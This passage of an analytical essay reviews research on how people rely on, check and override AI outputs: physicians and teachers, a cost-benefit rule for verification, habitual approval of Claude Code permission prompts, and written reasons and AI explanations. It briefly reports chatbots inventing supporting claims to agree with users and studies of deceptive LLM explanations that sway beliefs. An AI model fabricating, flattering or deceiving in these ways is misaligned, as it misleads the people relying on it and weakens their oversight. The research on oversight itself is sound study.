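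The Allegheny result is consistent with the bail study. The bail algorithm was working as designed, and its mistakes were the ordinary ones that occur when people behave unexpectedly. Those mistakes leave little trace in the file, unlike a miscalculated input, so the Allegheny result is good evidence that people can catch malfunctions but weaker evidence that they can improve on a tool that works. The Allegheny study also judged overrides against the score the tool should have shown, so an override that moved towards that score was right about the score but not necessarily about whether the child was in danger.

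### The same evidence under a different label

In the field, it's hard to know how much weight an AI's output deserved. Experiments can fix this by giving everyone the same evidence and changing only its stated source.

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 primary care physicians in Denmark to read six descriptions of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection and estimate the probability that each had a bacterial infection. The physicians then saw a positive or negative result for each patient and estimated the probability again. For half of the physicians, the result came from a urine dipstick, a cheap test they use routinely. For the others, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that drew on the patient's medical history and dipstick result.

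Both sources had the same stated accuracy. They gave a positive result for 80% of patients with an infection and a negative result for 60% of patients without one. A positive result is therefore twice as likely with an infection as without (80% against 40%), and a negative result is a third as likely (20% against 60%). A physician who starts with a 50% probability of infection should raise it to 67% after a positive result and lower it to 25% after a negative one.

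Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points less after an AI result, a reduction of 41%. Applying the estimates from Huang and colleagues to a physician who starts at 50% gives the following:

| Result | Correct probability | Average response to dipstick | Average response to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
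| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The physicians used dipstick results almost perfectly. With the AI, they fell short mostly after negative results, which are more informative than positive ones. Doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out an infection, but they had no such rule for the AI, even though its accuracy figures were identical. Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were also 15 percentage points less likely to drop the prescription after a negative result if it came from the AI rather than the dipstick.

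The average also combines physicians who largely ignored the AI with physicians who responded to it. About a third (34.1%) changed their estimates by less than three points for most patients, compared with only 6.7% for the dipstick. If this first group did not change their estimates at all, the others must have changed theirs by about 16 points on average, which is not far from the normal response to a dipstick. The first group's behaviour is closer to disregarding the AI than to overriding it, since nothing shows that they considered its result and found a reason in the case to reject it.

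In written comments, physicians who ignored the AI tended to express general distrust or complain that they couldn't see how it worked. One wrote, "I don't trust AI yet". None of the physicians mentioned liability, so fear of blame doesn't explain their behaviour, though it might in a country with more malpractice suits than Denmark. Those who ignored the AI didn't seem to be worse doctors. They prescribed similarly to the others, but their clinics used email and video consultations less.

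Equal accuracy doesn't quite settle whether physicians were wrong to give the AI less weight. The AI drew on the patient's history, and the physicians had already read some of that history in the case description, including other illnesses and current prescriptions, so its result may have partly repeated evidence they had already counted. Reading accuracy figures on a screen is also different from having seen a test work for twenty years. These points might justify some caution, but they don't explain why physicians who did use the AI gave its positive results full weight and discounted only the negative ones.

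Teachers in Greece made a different mistake. In a preregistered study, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers to review a piece of student work already graded 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an algorithm had. They then gave their own grade.

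Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the overly harsh 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. Teachers ended up 1.38 points off on average if they believed a colleague had given the 5, and 1.58 points off if they believed an algorithm had. The gap is about 14% of the colleague figure, and rises to 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. The researchers write that teachers were less likely to adjust harsh grades from an AI, but the main result doesn't show how many teachers changed the 5, only how far the final grades were from the fair one.

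When the grade was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. The averages were 1.93 points off for the colleague and 1.81 for the algorithm. The label could still have an effect on lenient grades, because the margin of error includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh algorithm because they saw it as competent. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers answered the questions about competence only after they had graded, and the article also reports that they rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both situations. The experiment does show that distrust and deference can go together. Teachers' average willingness to let AI grade students was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, yet they changed the algorithm's harsh grades less than they changed a colleague's.

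The physicians gave the AI too little weight compared with a familiar instrument, and the teachers gave it too much compared with another person. This resembles the older split between algorithm aversion and appreciation, which also depended on what the algorithm was compared with. The errors that the teachers left in place under either label may be the more important finding. Even with a list showing which answers were correct, their grades were still off by an average of between 1.4 and 1.9 points.

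### Too much and too little in the same workforce

Underuse only partly describes how the Danish physicians used the AI. In a second part of the experiment, they saw three more patients with an AI result and a dipstick result side by side, and the two always agreed. Half of the physicians learned, with a reminder in every case, that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added little or no information. The other half learned that the AI had not used the dipstick, so the two results were separate pieces of evidence.

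Physicians who reasoned correctly would have moved about 7.3 percentage points less when the results overlapped. The two groups moved by almost the same amount, with a margin of error of about three points either way. This is direct evidence of correlation neglect in people working with an AI, which the ChatBench data could not provide. The neglect also affected treatment. Physicians were more likely to prescribe antibiotics when they saw a positive dipstick next to a positive AI result that already included it than when they saw an equally informative AI result alone.

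In a survey that took about twenty minutes, the same doctors gave an AI result too little weight when it appeared alone and too much when it appeared beside a redundant test. Telling them to trust the AI more would have helped with the first problem but not the second. For that, they needed to know what information the AI's result was based on.

Opposite errors can also come from different people and cancel out in the totals that a manager sees. Suppose an AI contradicts a clinic's physicians in 90 cases and is right in 60 of them. A third of the physicians ignore it, and the rest always switch to its answer. If the cases are spread evenly, the physicians who ignore the AI reject it in 20 cases where it is right, and the others follow it in 20 cases where it is wrong. That makes 40 errors, compared with 30 if everyone had followed the AI every time. But the clinic switched in 60 cases, the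 same number in which the AI was right, so its reliance on the AI looks perfect in the totals.

Separate figures for each physician would show the split immediately, but someone would have to check the cases to find out which of the AI's answers were wrong.

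## When do people check AI outputs, and why does checking become routine?

Checking an AI's answers takes work. A radiologist has to find the patient's old scan, and a lawyer has to read the judgment that a chatbot cited. People who skip this work may trust the AI too much, or they may have concluded, correctly, that checking would take more effort than it was worth.

### When is a check worth its cost?

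An office worker uses a chatbot to summarise supplier contracts. Comparing a summary with its contract takes her 3 minutes. About 5% of the summaries contain an error, such as a wrong delivery date, and she would find 60% of those errors if she checked. An uncaught error takes 40 minutes to fix.

A simple rule illustrates her choice. Checking pays when:

q × d × L > c

Here q is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, L is the loss she avoids by finding it, and c is the time the check takes. With these figures, a check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 40 = 1.2 minutes on average but takes 3 minutes, so she skips it. If an error took 200 minutes to fix, a check would save 6 minutes on average and would be worth doing.

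The rule is rough. It leaves out the chance that she will "correct" a summary that was right, and what she learns about q by checking. If she never checks, she won't notice when the chatbot starts making more mistakes.

The person who checks an output is often not the one who suffers from its errors. Suppose an error in a summary takes the company 200 minutes to repair, but the employee who could check the summary does only 40 minutes of that work and the purchasing department does the rest. Checking would take her 3 minutes and save her 1.2 on average, so she skips it, although it would save the company a net 3 minutes per summary. If other people did all the repair work, only conscience or an instruction would give her a reason to check, however high the error rate.

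Better models also change the calculation, because they lower q. In the table below, the worker bears the full loss of 200 minutes, so she checks whenever the error rate is above 2.5%:

| Error rate | Average saving from a check | Does she check? | Errors per 1,000 summaries | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 minutes | yes | 50 | 20 |
| 3% | 3.6 minutes | yes | 30 | 12 |
| 2% | 2.4 minutes | no | 20 | 20 |
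| 1% | 1.2 minutes | no | 10 | 10 |

When the error rate falls from 3% to 2%, she stops checking, so more errors get through. She is still right to stop, since she saves 3,000 minutes of checking and loses 1,600 minutes to the 8 extra errors. But in her case, the same person saves the time and bears the loss. If the summaries were medication lists, the staff would save the time and the patients would suffer the extra errors, so a more accurate model could leave patients worse off.

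### Paying people to stay vigilant

An employer could try to get people to check by paying them for accuracy. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models an employer who hires people to correct an AI's work and pays them according to the accuracy of the final result. If the office worker earns a bonus for each correct summary, checking raises her chance of earning it by q × d, so the bonus must be worth at least c / (q × d) to make her check. That is 100 minutes' pay at an error rate of 5%, 500 at 1% and 5,000 at 0.1%. The employer also has to pay the bonus on nearly every summary, because nearly all of them are right whether or not she checks.

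The paper proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The proof extends work by Bastani and Cachon, who call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational organisation might respond by delaying the AI, using it without review and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps its staff alert.

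The paradox depends on how the employer pays the checker. At an error rate of 5%, a reward of 100 minutes' pay for each error found would motivate the same check. She would find an error in 3% of summaries, so the reward would cost an average of only 3 minutes' pay per summary. However, someone would have to confirm each reported error, and she would have a reason to report trivial ones.

Checking also takes less time if people can tell where an AI is likely to fail, which is why Bastani and Cachon favour systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose the chatbot is wrong in 2% of summaries overall, but in 8% of those for contracts with handwritten changes, which make up a fifth of the total. Checking every summary would take more time than it saves, but checking only the summaries of contracts with handwritten changes takes 600 minutes per 1,000 summaries produced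 and saves about 1,900, because it catches nearly 10 of the 20 errors.

### How much does it cost to check an answer?

The effort needed to check an AI's answer seems to affect whether people check it, at least on puzzles. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked online participants which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its suggestion, while others also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

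Without the path, people accepted wrong suggestions more often on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on small ones (10 by 10). The path made no clear difference at either size, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help on medium mazes. On large mazes (50 by 50), it made people less likely to accept a wrong exit. The researchers explain this by saying that tracing a path through a small maze takes about as long as solving it, whereas in a large maze the path saves a long search.

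In a second experiment, some people received the path as written directions ("left, left, up, right"). They accepted wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as often as people who saw no path at all. The directions contained the same information as the highlighting, but following them on the maze took more effort. In a fourth experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents rather than 1 cent. In the rule, highlighting lowered c and the larger bonus raised L, and both led to more checking.

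Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice and not an unavoidable feature of how people think. Their experiments support this for a task with a definite answer, in which people had practised, received feedback and seen the AI fail. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. But a program that can detect the crossed wall could reject the path by itself, so we can learn little from this result about errors that only a person can find.

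Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare mazes to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions take a very long time to find but little time to check. Few AI tasks resemble mazes in this way. When an AI answers a question about Einstein's birthplace by pointing to a sentence in a trusted source, a person can check the answer by reading that sentence. But when an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the review may still end by calling the film terrible. To check the label, the person has to read the whole review, which is the work the AI was meant to save.

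Fok and Weld tested their idea on 29 comparisons from earlier research, asking whether people with an AI and its explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. They judged that the explanation did not allow verification in 24 of the comparisons. The combination did better in only three of these, and it was unclear whether the explanations had helped in those three. The combination did better in all five of the comparisons where they judged that the explanation allowed verification. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and could see the results when they did so.

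Some outputs can't be checked against the outcome before the decision is due. A judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will miss his court date can look for mistakes in the file, but she can't check whether he will appear. In the rule, d is close to zero for most errors of this kind, so a larger L does little to justify checking. This matches the bail decisions described earlier, where most judges gained nothing by overriding the software.

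Some checks may also be able to confirm an AI's answer but not refute it. If the maze AI draws a path that crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but another route to the same exit may exist. Similarly, a radiologist who sees that software has marked a spot outside the lung knows that its reasoning has failed, but not whether the patient has cancer, so she has to read the scan from the beginning.

### What workers say they check

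In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used tools such as ChatGPT at work. The participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in about 59% of them. They counted setting goals and rewriting prompts as critical thinking, as well as checking the results.

Lee and colleagues conclude that AI shifts effort from gathering information to verifying it, as many participants described. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws said that it made things up to agree with him, so he had to spend time checking its answers. But 111 participants said that finding information had become easier, and only 56 mentioned extra effort because the AI could be wrong.

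The shift was limited, judging by participants' ratings of whether AI had made six kinds of thinking easier or harder. Evaluation, which includes checking quality, became harder in 16% of the tasks for which people rated it, but easier in 55%. Each of the other five kinds became harder in only 4–5%. Either the AI helped people to check or they checked less thoroughly, and the ratings cannot distinguish the two.

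People's reasons for checking, and for not checking, correspond closely to the parts of the rule:

- The chance of error: 83 participants mentioned trusting or relying on the AI as a reason not to think critically. Each extra point of confidence that the AI could do a task went with about half the odds that the person reported any critical thinking.
- The chance of finding an error: 58 said they had trouble inspecting the answer, for example because they didn't know the subject. People with more confidence in their ability to evaluate the answer were more likely to report critical thinking.
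- The loss: 116 said they thought critically to avoid a bad outcome, while 55 described tasks too trivial to bother with.
- The cost: 44 lacked time. One, a sales representative, had to meet a daily quota or risk losing his job.

Checking also depended on who would bear the loss from a mistake. A participant who used ChatGPT to write documents for her professional registration as a pharmacist double-checked them because a mistake could lead to her suspension. Another, who used it for marketing pages, left verification to "another part of the team". This may be a sensible division of labour, but it fails if those colleagues assume that the writer has already checked. The survey did not collect their views.

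These are people's own accounts of their work, and the numbers are how many people raised a subject without being specifically asked about it. The link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking is only a correlation. People may think less because they are confident, or they may be most confident about easy tasks that need little thought.

### Checking with another AI

In the survey, 114 participants mentioned verifying information by comparing the AI's answer with another source or with what they already knew, which was the most common method. For example, a nurse compared a leaflet for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines. Another 23 participants looked up the sources that the AI had cited. Checking against guidelines or cited sources counts as verification because they exist independently of the answer.

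Less often, participants put the question to another generative AI tool. This is closer to seeking confirmation, because the second tool may make the same mistake. For example, the three newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried all got the same film question wrong.

Asking the same model again is an even weaker check, but it can catch random slips. If the model made one in a calculation, asking again in a new conversation may produce a different answer and reveal it. If the model never learned the fact or misread the question, it will probably repeat the error. One participant in the survey complained that a tool kept recommending the same wrong fix for his code even after he asked for a different one. Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation can also make a chatbot abandon a correct answer.

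A quick check that is useful by itself can do harm by replacing a better one. Suppose the office worker asks the chatbot whether its summary is right, with 200 minutes at stake. Asking takes half a minute and, to choose a figure for illustration, reveals 10% of errors. By the rule it is worth doing, because it saves 0.05 × 0.1 × 200 = 1 minute on average. But if the chatbot says "yes" and she thinks asking finds 60% of errors, as reading the contract would, she will believe that the chance of an error has fallen from 5% to about 2%. That is below the 2.5% at which reading the contract is worthwhile, so she won't read it. The chance of an error is actually still about 4.5%, so she should have read it.

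The same confusion can occur without a second AI. A programmer who runs an AI's code and sees no error message has verified only that the code runs. If he then asks the AI to write tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding of the task as the code, and the code will pass despite the error.

### Why people miss rare errors

In the rule, d stays the same when q falls. In practice, people find a smaller share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

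*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this effect occurs even in trained radiologists and US airport security officers, and that drivers are more likely to miss road hazards when hazards become rare.

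*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians who screen for breast cancer missed cancers when 1% of cases had one, but found the same cancers when 50% did. In the first setting, they also thought the cancers were part of their normal work, while in the second they knew the cases belonged to an experiment. The researchers doubt that motivation explains the result, since people should try harder for what seem to be real patients.

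Part of the effect is a reasonable adjustment. When targets are rare, a doubtful shape is more likely to be harmless, so people should require more evidence before reporting it. As a result, they raise fewer false alarms and miss more targets. But people may also get used to answering "nothing there" and give that answer before they have finished looking.

Adding reviewers doesn't always reduce errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label data for AI systems. In one part of the study, where 10% of the items were targets, the average person missed 51.1% of the targets. Combining more people's answers usually reduced errors in this research, but not these misses. A majority vote works only if each voter is right more often than not, and here most people tended to make the same mistake.

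Another possible remedy is to make targets less rare by inserting extra cases known to contain one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this did not increase the share of cancers detected compared with having two people screen each case. The order of work can matter too. In experiments with software that marks possible cancers, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that people missed fewer cancers, and raised no more false alarms, when they searched before seeing the marks than when the marks were there from the start.

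Most of this research concerns rare targets, such as tumours and weapons, rather than rare mistakes by an AI. Mistakes can be common even when targets are rare. For example, a cancer screening program may wrongly flag many healthy patients. The closest evidence on rare mistakes comes from older research on automation, which *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises. People who monitor a highly reliable system check it less as its failures become rarer. They may be responding sensibly to a lower q, paying less attention, or both.

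A better model can reduce the value of a check in two ways, because it makes fewer errors and the person checking may find a smaller share of them. Suppose the chatbot's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and, because errors are rarer, the office worker finds 30% of them instead of 60%. If catching an error saves 200 minutes, the average saving per check falls from 6 minutes to 0.6. Her boredom with checking would then be a fairly accurate guide to its value, even though the boredom is partly responsible for that value being low.

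### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Some software asks people to approve an AI's actions many times an hour. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, does programming work in a series of steps, such as editing files and running commands. In its manual mode, it asks the user for permission before individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. When Claude Code instead presents a plan for the work, users reject 39% of the plans.

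Most commands are safe and routine, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The 97% approval rate therefore does not show that people approve without reading. As with any acceptance rate, you also need to know which 3% people reject to judge how carefully they check.

Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. About 17% stopped it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

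Someone who rejected 3% of prompts at random would stop 3% of dangerous commands. The testers did better than that early on, so some of them were reading. After 50 prompts, they were doing little better. (The 3% comes from ordinary users and not from the testers, so the comparison is only approximate.)

The testers were not working on their own projects and had no data of their own to lose, so for them L in the rule was close to zero. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and may have thought their task was to finish the code. A developer whose command could delete her employer's customer records has much more reason to read the prompt. The study therefore probably overstates how often developers approve dangerous commands in their own work, although nobody has measured by how much.

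The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with people approving out of habit as the prompts accumulate, but tiredness would have a similar effect, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers saw the dangerous command that late. It also published the figures to support a new default in which an automated check replaces most of the prompts.

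Users' settings give some evidence from real projects. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. These users had decided that reading the prompts wasn't worth the interruption. Some of them may have been working in a disposable copy of their files, where a bad command does little damage.

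Unlike commands, a plan comes once, before the work begins, and the user knows better than the software what she wants. A bad plan can waste an hour, and she can judge it by reading a page, so in the rule q and L are both fairly high and c is low. The 39% rejection rate shows that the same people who approve nearly every command will object when they can answer the question and care about it. A rejection may mean only that the user prefers another approach, so the rate doesn't measure how often people find plans dangerous or wrong.

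### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People who approve fewer steps individually may still be supervising the work. An Anthropic study of millions of interactions, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

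Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This would use attention efficiently, because a few checks of odd-looking results would replace many checks of commands that are almost always safe.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. People corrected the agent or supplied missing technical context in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which give them more reasons to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from the average new user from the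 start.

Watching an agent and interrupting it also works only for mistakes that a person can see in time. A developer who notices the agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and undo the change, but if it deletes a database in one command, the data is gone before she has read the line. Approval in advance is the only human check that could prevent such harm, so it is a serious problem if people approve these actions without reading them.

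More complicated work also receives less oversight. Among developers who built their own tools on Anthropic's models, some form of human oversight covered 87% of the AI's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Part of the difference is probably due to the time checking takes, since a person can judge an edited line at a glance but may need hours to understand one step in writing a compiler. An undetected mistake may well do more harm in the complex task, so the stakes probably don't explain the difference.

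### When the habit is to say no

People can override software out of habit, just as they can accept its output out of habit. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn that it interacts with another drug or that the dose is high. Clinicians override most of these alerts, much of the time by habit. Many of the alerts concern a risk the doctor already knows, or a combination of drugs the patient has taken safely for years. After dismissing dozens of them, the doctor may dismiss the next one without reading it.

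That last response is disregard, but the hospital will record it as an override. Nor can anyone tell from the records alone whether the dismissals do harm. If 5 of 100 alerts matter, a doctor who dismisses all 100 is right 95 times but makes all 5 mistakes the system is meant to prevent.

A permission prompt stops a programmer's work until he approves the command, and a drug alert stops a doctor's until she dismisses it. The programmer who approves every command and the doctor who dismisses every alert are both choosing the button that lets them carry on working. Neither deference to machines nor distrust of them explains both choices. If the prescribing software instead changed the dose automatically and asked the doctor to confirm, the same habit would probably lead her to accept the change.

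## Do required reasons, delays and explanations improve the decision?

A designer who wants people to stop clicking whichever button lets them continue can make them wait or give their own answer before they see the AI's output, show an explanation with the output, or ask for a reason when they are about to accept or override it. The designer can also make the software give advice less often.

A required reason, delay or explanation helps people tell right AI outputs from wrong ones only if it widens the gap between how often they accept each. If both acceptance rates fall by the same amount, people have only become more cautious.

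### Eight suggestions, four of them flawed

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested written reasons in a data science course at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data, and GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for revising it. By design, four suggestions were sound and four were flawed. One flawed suggestion offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended an irrelevant data source. A third was wrong about what the results would show. The last was to put the main hypothesis after a long background section, which doesn't suit a short proposal. A hand check of 152 suggestions found that 147 were sound or flawed as intended.

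Students saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI content can include mistakes. One randomly chosen group of 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another group of 64 did the same but also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

| | Decision only | Decision with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
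| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who had to give reasons accepted each of the four flawed suggestions less often. They accepted sound suggestions slightly more often, though that difference could easily be chance. Their acceptance rate was 45 points higher for sound suggestions than for flawed ones, compared with 16 points among students who gave no reasons, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. They made the right decision, rejecting a flawed suggestion or accepting a sound one, about 73% of the time, compared with 58% for the other students.

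Students had to give a reason for accepting a suggestion as well as for rejecting one, so a student who accepted all eight still had to write eight reasons. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, could avoid giving a reason by following the recommendation. If only rejections had required a reason in the experiment, accepting everything would have been the quickest way to finish, and more of the flawed suggestions might have got through. This is a guess, because the experiment had no such group. For the same reason, an organisation cannot cite these results in support of a form that staff fill in only when they override.

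### One click to accept everything

Tao and colleagues point out that commercial writing assistants often return a long list of suggestions followed by a single question about whether to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, while accepting only some requires the user to judge and act on each one. The interface therefore favours acceptance regardless of the suggestions' quality.

A third group, of 62 students, used an interface of this kind, which first asked whether to accept all, some or none of the suggestions. A software fault stopped those who chose "some" from selecting more than one, so the only usable result is the share who accepted everything. That share was 32%, almost the same as the 31% among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately. Having to click eight times instead of once does not seem to have made students think about the suggestions.

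Tao and colleagues conclude that the request for a reason made the difference. They acknowledge that their experiment can't separate its effect from that of the extra time spent writing, or from suspicion, since being asked for reasons hints that some suggestions may be bad. They doubt that suspicion explains the result, because students didn't reject more of the sound suggestions. That rules out blanket suspicion, but a student who suspects flaws may also read more carefully and so catch more of them. A group that had to write something equally long but unrelated to the quality of the suggestions would help settle the question.

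Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for the eight decisions was 297 seconds with required reasons and 121 seconds without. That is about 22 extra seconds per suggestion, or 37 minutes per 100. Half of the suggestions in this class were flawed, so the 24-point fall in acceptance would keep out 12 flawed suggestions per 100, at about 3 minutes each. If only one suggestion in ten were flawed and students caught the same share, they would keep out 2.4 per 100, at about 15 minutes each. The time per flawed suggestion could be even higher, because people tend to find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Required reasons therefore look more suitable for a few important decisions than for frequent permission prompts.

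Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who require much more writing. Their students keep a log with 50 to 75 words of justification for each AI output. At 60 words each, justifying the eight suggestions in this experiment would have taken 480 words, more than the 359 words in the average student's proposal.

### What the students wrote

Many of the students' reasons had very little substance. Students who accepted a flawed suggestion most often gave a vague endorsement, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others relied on a general rule ("extra evidence always nice") without asking whether the evidence was real or relevant. Some repeated the benefits claimed in the suggestion, such as better flow. A few rejected every flawed suggestion with the same reason, "Not really necessary". Those rejections were all correct, but the reason doesn't show that the students had noticed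 anything wrong.

Students dealt best with the faulty inference, and most of those who rejected it correctly identified the error. They did worse with the made-up theory. Only 14 of those who rejected it mentioned a factual problem, while 18 others objected only that it contradicted their proposal or was irrelevant to it. These 18 might have accepted an equally fictitious theory that supported their argument.

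Students who spotted the invention often did so because they already knew something about theories of learning. Tao and colleagues worry that requiring reasons will mostly help people who are already well prepared, widening the gap between them and everyone else. They couldn't test this because the activity was anonymous and they hadn't measured what each student knew beforehand. They also didn't examine whether the revised proposals were better.

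The results suggest that people can make better decisions even when the reasons they write are poor. Perhaps having to write anything made students read the suggestion again. If so, a manager who collects such reasons may get better decisions from staff but will learn little about how they made them. The activity was ungraded, and for a mark students might have written fuller reasons, or just longer ones with no more thought behind them.

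### When the AI supplies the reasons

Software can also give reasons for its own output, which are meant to help people notice bad reasoning and override the answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that study after study has found explanations don't reduce over-reliance. They can even increase it. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a 2021 experiment in which adding explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct.

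*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 228 screeners decided which of 48 early-stage ideas from a real health equity competition should go forward. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely than those working alone to decide as it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales made screeners more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve their decisions. They were more likely to follow rationales that were persuasively written and consistent across the judging criteria.

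The 19% increase compares people with AI to people without it, so it does not measure how much the rationales added. The working paper by Lane and Boussioux (2025) also gives the increase as 19 percentage points, which is a different quantity. If unaided screeners had agreed with the AI on 60% of ideas, an increase of 19% would bring agreement to about 71%, while an increase of 19 percentage points would bring it to 79%.

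The 2025 abstract reported that AI recommendations, with or without rationales, outperformed screening without AI. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, instead quotes the researchers as finding that only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. In both accounts, adding rationales made screeners more likely to follow the AI but no more accurate. According to Wright, the researchers found that rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a screener correctly rejects a bad recommendation, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

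Screeners who were given rationales rejected more ideas that an independent expert panel would have put forward. The panel's opinion is a reasonable standard, but nobody knows which of the rejected ideas would have succeeded. Wright calls all 228 screeners experienced evaluators, whereas *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) describes them as 72 experts and 156 community screeners. It would be useful to know how each group responded to the rationales, since a company is more likely to have its own specialists screen ideas.

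A fluent explanation can also be false. In an online experiment with 589 people, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive AI explanations persuaded people more than honest ones (*Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*). These explanations were meant to mislead, so the result may exaggerate the danger from ordinary mistakes. Still, it suggests that an explanation's persuasiveness is weak evidence that the answer is right.

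### Overriding for a suspicious reason

Explanations can make people override an AI more often without helping them recognise when it is wrong. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), participants read short biographies and decided, with an AI's recommendation, whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Explanations highlighted the words behind the recommendation. When the highlighted words were related to gender, participants thought the AI was less fair and overrode it more often, but they were no better at telling its right recommendations from its wrong ones.

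If a system labels someone a teacher and highlights the word "she", a reader has good reason to distrust the method. But some of the women it labels as teachers are teachers, and the highlighted word doesn't help the reader identify them. To override the system accurately, the reader needs evidence about the person's job, such as a mention of doctoral students.

People may still have a reason to override such a system, since doing so can counter errors that follow a stereotype. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a parole experiment in which explanations about fairness made the combined decisions of people and AI fairer. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and explanations to control the size and direction of the bias. They accept that this limits what the results show about real systems, whose explanations might not reveal a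 bias so clearly. Fairness and accuracy are separate aims, so an organisation that adds explanations should decide which it wants to improve.

### Which explanations help?

An explanation can help people make better decisions when it contains information they didn't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments by comparing the information in the explanations with the information people were already using. In one experiment, participants tried to detect deceptive text, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. In the other, participants judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations helped little because they contained hardly any information about the right answer that people hadn't already picked up by reading.

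A coloured box around a spot that a radiologist has already noticed gives her no new information, but a note that the spot has grown by two millimetres since March might change her mind, and she can check it against the old scan. The reanalysis suggests that designers first test people without explanations, find out what information they lack, and then choose explanations that supply it.

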